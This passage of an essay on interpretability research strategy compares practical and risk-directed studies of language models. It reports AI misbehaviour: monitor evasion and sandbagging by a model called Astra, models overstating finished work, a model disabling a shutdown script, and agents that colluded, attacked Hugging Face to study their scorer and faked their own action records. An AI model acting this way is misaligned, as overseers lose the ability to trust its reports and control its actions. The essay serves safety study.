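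One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts like this, swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the "spider" direction did not simply contain the number 8.

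The team also tested how much of the information a probe detects affects the model's answers. They made a probe for each unstated concept and split it into two parts, a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and the rest. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the team prevented the change from indirectly affecting the relevant J-lens directions. Most of what the probes detected seems to have had little to do with how the model reached its answers. Earlier researchers' probes for factual errors may have the same weakness.

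Many tasks do not depend on the J-lens directions. After reading a Spanish passage, Claude could name the language and an author who wrote in it. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, Claude named French and Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve these directions either, so the study doesn't show whether the account of how GPT-2 stores facts also holds for Claude.

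The study draws more on older methods than on older findings. The researchers credit the logit lens and work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used a similar average to get from a subject such as Miles Davis to an attribute such as "trumpet". The researchers also use probes, steering, ablation and patching, some of which were developed or tested in research on bias and factual errors. But their main experiments don't rely on any particular head or layer identified in GPT-2.

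The J-lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and outsiders can't check the results on Claude because they can't inspect its activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests J-lens steering on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion weights. In 18 of the models, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of words at that depth, but for 98.7% nearer the end. J-lens steering therefore works across several families, though it sometimes requires a different layer. These results don't show that the models also reason through the same directions, as Claude seems to.

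### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Anthropic also used the J-lens in safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout when the model seemed to recognise a test, and removing the directions for those words could make the model misbehave in ways it had not before. Methods like this will matter more if models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

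A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor without a move away from LLMs, and this has already happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

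Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to hide things. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and says it behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, and OpenAI says that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

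Astra's design may make monitoring harder. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing a token, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there responded that the company had limited the looping. A few loops need not make much difference, since running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. But a company may find it easy to add more loops later. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline to looping.

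Looping may be less of a problem for people who read activations. Someone who experimented with Ouro-2.6B, a looped model, reported that the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could concentrate on the few tokens where the prediction changed. But this is an informal result from one small model, and knowing that a prediction changed does not necessarily explain why.

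Choosing a research topic because of future risks does not guarantee that the results will last. Research on chain-of-thought monitoring is largely directed at such risks, yet monitoring became less reliable from one OpenAI model to the next. The explanation of attention sinks came largely from attempts to save memory, and it proved useful in hybrid models with hundreds of billions of weights. These two examples can't show which kind of research generally lasts longer.

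### Whether the feared systems already exist

In September 2026, OpenAI put Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Much of the case for redirecting research assumes that the dangerous systems are still to come, which was true when Nardo wrote in 2025.

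Current models also misbehave, which matters because ability alone does not make a system dangerous in the way critics fear. In April 2026, the AI safety research group Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on one researcher's long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task, said they had finished and played down what was missing. On very hard tasks they commonly cheated without making it clear. Their write-ups sometimes convinced other AIs checking the work, occasionally even when the researcher had told those AIs to look for that kind of cheating. But if the researcher asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it had not.

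These are one person's impressions, and the writer says people who supervise a model closely on ordinary programming tasks should see less of this. The writer thinks there is about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like these, but expects it to persist where even experts find the work hard to judge. The problem already affects customers who pay for unfinished work. The writer also fears that AIs with the same fault will do poor safety research, and that more capable ones could eventually seize power to protect the appearance of success. Research on why models overstate their work would therefore help current users and also address future risks.

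The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. OpenAI had set thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some of the tasks were impossible and that agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

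Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove a successful hack. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assignment. The agents also studied how to alter records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records, all on a small scale.

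The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so some details may be wrong. One of them, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

Ruthenis and Byrnes could reply that these are still not the systems they have in mind. Ruthenis worries about a mind that can plot in secret, and Byrnes about one that relentlessly pursues its own goals. Redwood Research's post attributes the misbehaviour to a jumble of habits that worked in training rather than to coherent misaligned goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they left much of their planning in messages and written reasoning that people could read afterwards.

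This reply is fair as a claim about AGI, but it makes their kind of AGI less central to the danger. Ruthenis had doubted that LLMs would become general agents by planning in text, but agents that reason in text have now carried out an attack over several days. This shows that an AI can do serious harm without being AGI of the kind he describes. Byrnes had warned that a system rewarded for not lying learns not to get caught, and the agents' attempts to alter their own records look a lot like that. The incident therefore somewhat supports his second scenario, in which reinforcement learning makes LLMs themselves dangerous.

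None of this shows that knowing about gender directions or stored facts would have helped prevent the attack. METR relied mainly on the agents' messages and transcripts rather than their activations. But if models like these are already among the systems people fear, a finding can be useful as long as it holds from one generation of LLMs to the next, even if it doesn't apply to an unknown kind of mind. Researchers can test whether findings hold across generations.

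## Whether research aimed at future risks would teach more for the same effort

A finding about today's models can be true and hold for their successors, and still be a poor use of effort. People who want to redirect research therefore only have to show that other work would teach more for the same effort, not that practical work teaches nothing.

### A comparison with invented numbers

To compare two possible studies, we can multiply the chance that each will find something by the chance that the finding will transfer to later systems, and by the worth of a finding that does. Dividing by effort allows for studies of different lengths:

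value per unit of effort = (chance of a finding × chance of transfer × worth) / effort

Suppose a practical study and a risk-directed one would each take a year, and a finding that transfers to later systems is worth 1 unit. The practical study has a 30% chance of finding something, since the fault already exists, and any finding has a 50% chance of transferring. The risk-directed study has a 20% chance of finding something, because current models seldom show the behaviour, but any finding has an 80% chance of transferring, because the researchers chose a problem they expect later systems to share. The expected value is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 units for the practical study and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the risk-directed one. If the practical finding had a 60% chance of transferring instead, the practical study would be worth more, at 0.18 units.

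The two studies are equally valuable if the practical one has about a 53% chance of transfer, and nobody can estimate such a chance well enough to tell 53% from 50%. If each of the practical study's two probabilities could be as low as half my estimate or as high as twice it, the study's value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.6. Comparisons across models help with existing findings, such as the explanation of attention sinks, but are of little help with a study that nobody has run.

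Two people could agree on every probability and still choose different studies because they want different things from the findings. Someone who wants to know how transformers work may value a mechanism equally whether it concerns pronouns or deception, but someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may value the finding about deception ten times as much, which makes the comparison 1.6 against 0.15.

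The comparison also assumes that the same money could pay for either study. If a funder would pay only for the practical one, redirecting the work would lose the 0.15 without gaining anything.

### Google DeepMind's change of policy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability researchers had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that they think people must solve for AGI to go well, and they prefer those where their skills give them an advantage.

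The team gives two main reasons. First, recent models do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as noticing that they are being tested, so researchers can now study more of the important questions experimentally. Second, the team had been disappointed by its own and others' progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

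Under the new policy, a project starts from a goal that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. The researchers then look for a proxy task they can measure on a current model. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. They may also follow their curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything an objective test can confirm.

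The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how Claude recognises a test. The team points out that the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened, but the higher rate doesn't rule it out.

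Risk-directed work of this kind doesn't always teach us about transformers. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They got a quick, useful answer to a safety question without needing any information about activations.

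Another project the team supervised did show something about how models produce behaviour. Two researchers compared a model before and after training that taught it to reason in writing. The two versions' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model goes back over its work. The original model could continue quite well after "Wait" but was bad at judging when to write it. The researchers then had the original model write the answers and used the trained one only to decide when to go back over the work. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement, which suggests that the training had largely taught the model when to use an ability it already had.

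Google DeepMind thinks that when a model is far from the systems people fear, most discoveries about it are useful mainly as evidence of which methods work. By this standard, the research on familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 mattered more for showing that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about false answers. Most of what practical researchers learned about GPT-2 would also matter little, though their methods could still be very useful. The team is also wary of model organisms, because an artificial model may have quirks that don't generalise. Aiming research at future risks therefore doesn't guarantee the 80% chance of transfer in my example.

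The team also claims that research with feedback makes faster progress "per unit effort", which is close to the claim we need to test. But it supports this with examples from experience, not a count of what different kinds of project have produced. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that this approach occupies the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

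### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders did a lot to change the team's mind. These are the extra networks that had found the "known" and "unknown" directions in Gemma 2. If each direction they found stood for one concept, researchers could read a model's activations almost like a list of words. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the original activations with a given number of directions.

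In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda says he didn't learn much from the first half of that year. The reproductions became more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be before they were useful.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested sparse autoencoders on a task that other people cared about. The task was to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, even when the request included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different collections, including new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

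Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single direction from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training data, and one that used about 20 directions did well on prompts like those it had seen but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new prompts, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful directions should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training prompts than a probe that can use every number in an activation.

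The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Even this advantage is doubtful, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods gave similar results in the search for such accidental patterns. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, says that promising early results repeatedly fooled them, then disappeared once they had found a strong simple method for comparison. Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what to look for. When they already know which concept to detect or change, probes and steering vectors do better.

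The sparse autoencoder work was already aimed at future risks, since the team had hoped all along that reverse-engineering would help AGI go well. But the team lacked a task at which the method could clearly fail. Practical researchers usually have one, because a method for correcting facts, for example, either works on rephrased questions or doesn't. The episode is therefore better evidence for using demanding tests than for redirecting research towards any particular topic, including future risks.

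### Whether useful results drive out understanding

The harmful-request experiment settled which detector to use, but not how Gemma represents harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not represent it as a single concept, in which case the linear probe picks up a mixture of concepts. Or Gemma may have a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. These are very different explanations of how a transformer represents what a user wants, but a company that needs a detector has no reason to find out which is right.

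Yogesh makes roughly this complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet under the new policy the results have to compete with methods that don't look inside. Yogesh thinks only the methods that win that competition will survive, whether or not anyone has learned something about the model. Researchers could in principle score understanding and practical success separately, but Yogesh expects that only practical success will count in the end, and would prefer researchers to commit openly to one goal or the other.

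The post's example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, which trains Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text. For example, the text might say that the model is thinking about being tested. Anthropic warns that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the text may describe something the activation does not contain. Yogesh concludes that the method may fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor. But one new method with acknowledged limits doesn't show that practical success is replacing understanding across the field, and a translation that is sometimes wrong can still give researchers an idea to check by other means.

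Google DeepMind partly anticipated the complaint, since it lets a proxy task be a test of understanding. For example, if a researcher claims that one direction in the activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team counts a successful prediction like this as progress even if the result has no immediate use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper, also proposes judging research both by how well it explains models and by what the explanations let people do.

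Practical research only sometimes leads to explanations. Dettmers and colleagues saved memory without having to explain the outlier features, as Yogesh would predict. But engineers at Qualcomm and Alibaba, who were also trying to improve measured performance, explained attention sinks and tested the explanation in new models. They had a reason to look for the cause, because removing it could produce a better model than working around it.

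Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the new policy but worries about a different weakness. A proxy task may gradually stop tracking the goal, and the policy doesn't explain how a researcher would notice. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team tells researchers to keep looking for failures like this, but Amer asks when they should look and who should do it.

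### How far findings have spread

To learn how often research in one area helps another, we need counts rather than examples. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) measured how much research on understanding language models had influenced other language research. It analyzed a network of about 185,000 papers, made up of papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. It also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

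Most citations of this research came from work on other topics. Of the respondents who worked on other things, 60% said it gave them ideas for research and 65% said it changed their view of what models can do. Most respondents thought the previous five years of progress would have been possible without it, but slower. Those who worked on it themselves rated its effect on progress lower than the others did, perhaps because they had also read the weaker papers.

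Mosbach and colleagues then looked at papers outside interpretability and analysis research that had drawn heavily on that area's ten most cited works. More than a third of these papers proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias. The researchers also looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside the area, which mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods. Interpretability or analysis research had strongly influenced 22 of these papers but not the other 28. They conclude that such research probably did not drive the field's most influential work.

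These counts rely on a program that sorted most of the papers into subject areas, with many mistakes where the areas overlap, and on the search service Semantic Scholar to identify which citations showed strong influence. The network also started from conference papers, so it may miss influential work that appeared only on company blogs or forums such as LessWrong, where a lot of risk-directed interpretability is published. 41% of the respondents were doctoral students, who may judge importance differently from the people who build commercial models.

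One respondent raised the more basic objection that the survey asked whether the research was useful, and a study can be useful without being the best use of limited time and money. Mosbach and colleagues answer that the best use of effort depends on who is judging. Their results suggest that knowledge about models spreads to people with other aims, which supports Herd's claim that such work teaches something. The results don't show whether the same people would have learned more from a different project.

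### An accidental discovery about misalignment

Research aimed at future risks has had at least one striking, unplanned success. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others described emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. They had set out to study whether models know how their training has changed them. Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, that this matters because a model might develop a goal that its training never specified, such as pleasing the user, and it would help if the model could tell people about it.

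In one experiment, the group trained a model on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples identified the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the trained model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, which fitted the theory that models have some self-knowledge. But it also rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, and the group began to wonder whether the model had really become misaligned.

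Betley's account, *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, shows how easily the group could have missed the effect. They had already submitted a paper to a conference, and the insecure-code experiment was a low-priority addition. Betley spent the first month after the deadline on other things. While trying out the trained model, he happened to ask how aligned it was with human values, and was surprised when it rated itself low. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and after several attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

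Later researchers have used the discovery to study what training does inside a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions. This fits the suggestion that narrow training shifts a model along directions that also affect its behaviour elsewhere, although an overlap is weaker evidence than an intervention. Activations from before the training could also help predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers, so the differences between questions seem to come partly from what the model was already like.

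Both sides could cite this discovery. The project had a safety motive, and a company that only wanted to know whether its model wrote secure code would probably not have asked the model for its thoughts about humans. But the group had planned to answer a different question, and the training data concerned an ordinary software fault. As with the examples of Newton and Darwin, we also know about this one because it succeeded.

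### What medical patents can tell us

Medicine has much better records of how research spreads. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for both basic research, which aims at understanding, and applied research, which aims at a use. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li et al. (2017) followed 365,380 grants from 1980 to 2007 to see which contributed to patents. Only 8.4% of the grants were acknowledged directly in patents, but 31% had produced research that was cited in private companies' patents. Counting only direct products would therefore have missed most of the grants that somebody later built on.

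*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often they helped to produce patents. If language-model research works the same way, we should not expect a study's stated purpose to help us much in predicting whether other people will use it.

A citation doesn't prove that the patent depended on the research, since a company might have made the same invention anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, dealt with this by using quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications. These quirks gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. In their working paper, an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents.

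The comparison with AI is loose. The medical result compares basic with applied research, but practical and risk-directed AI research can each be either. Expert reviewers had also selected all these grants, and among weaker projects, the basic ones might have done worse than the applied ones. Drug companies have decades to use a discovery about cells, while an AI company may replace its models within a year. A patent also shows only that somebody hoped to profit from an idea, which doesn't tell us whether the idea would make a powerful AI safer.

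### When better models are part of the problem

Some critics think that improving today's models does harm. They argue that a lot of alignment research fixes faults in current models without good reason to expect the fixes to work on more powerful ones. They also argue that better-behaved models attract investment, which speeds up the development of dangerous AI. In their view, a wildly misaligned GPT-3 would not have threatened humanity's survival, but it would have made AI companies much less attractive to investors.

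One reply was that this experiment has more or less taken place. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved very badly, and many people found it charming. The critic answered that Microsoft would have struggled to win customers if it had been unable to stop the chatbot from ignoring instructions or insulting people. That seems right for a fault that persists, but it also means that Microsoft itself had a strong reason to fix the fault.

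If a company would have made the same repair a month later, an outside researcher who makes it first speeds up the industry by at most a month, and adds only a month's worth of benefit. This weakens both the objection to independent researchers and the case for their work. Work on faults that companies neglect adds more for users and probably does less to attract investors.

In the earlier example, a transfer chance of 60% made the practical study worth 0.18 units, against 0.16 for the risk-directed one. Subtracting 0.03 for the harm of faster AI development would put the practical study behind again. But the risk-directed study may speed up development too, since steering and better ways of finding hidden faults also make products more attractive. *What just happened?* blames alignment researchers for much of the acceleration. If Mosbach and colleagues are right that research on understanding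 models had little to do with the most influential new models, though, that research probably did little to speed up progress.

People who worry about AI disagree about how much weight to give such side effects. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post said that interpretability and the mathematical theory of agents were the only areas of AI safety that seemed reliably good. The commenter was unsure whether most other work, including training on human ratings, did more good than harm. Another replied that almost any action might backfire, even giving to charity, but that safety research as a whole substantially reduces the expected risk. Neither commenter offered a way to measure the harm that safety research might do.

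Researchers can also mislead themselves about what they have improved, because some safety tests mostly measure general ability. For example, a model that has learned more facts will make fewer false statements, so its score on a truthfulness test may rise even if it is no more likely to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is called safetywashing. A team can check for it by testing many models and measuring how closely their safety scores follow their general ability. If the two rise together almost perfectly, companies will improve the safety score anyway as they build stronger models, and a study that raises it adds little. This can happen whether or not the research is aimed at future risks, because a test can mostly measure general ability whatever it is called.

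### If AI agents do the research

All these comparisons assume that research effort is scarce. Google DeepMind reports that interpretability researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If agents become good enough to run both the practical and the risk-directed study in a week, the ratio between 0.15 and 0.16 will stay the same, but people will no longer have to choose between the two studies.

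The shortage may then be of people who can tell whether the results are right, since Redwood Research often found models overstating their work. A researcher can check a claimed correction of a fact by asking the model about it in several ways. Checking a claim that an agent has learned to detect deception is much harder, because the researcher first needs examples in which they know a model was deceiving people.

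Suppose the agents' time costs almost nothing, and a person needs one month to check the practical study and three to check the risk-directed one. The practical study is then worth 0.15 units per month of checking, and the risk-directed study about 0.05. Cheap automated research could therefore lead even people who care only about future risks to choose practical problems, unless they think a risk-directed finding is worth about three times as much, as many of them do. They might also expect companies to pay for checks on the practical results, since customers would notice the mistakes, and so prefer to spend their own time on results that nobody else has a reason to check.
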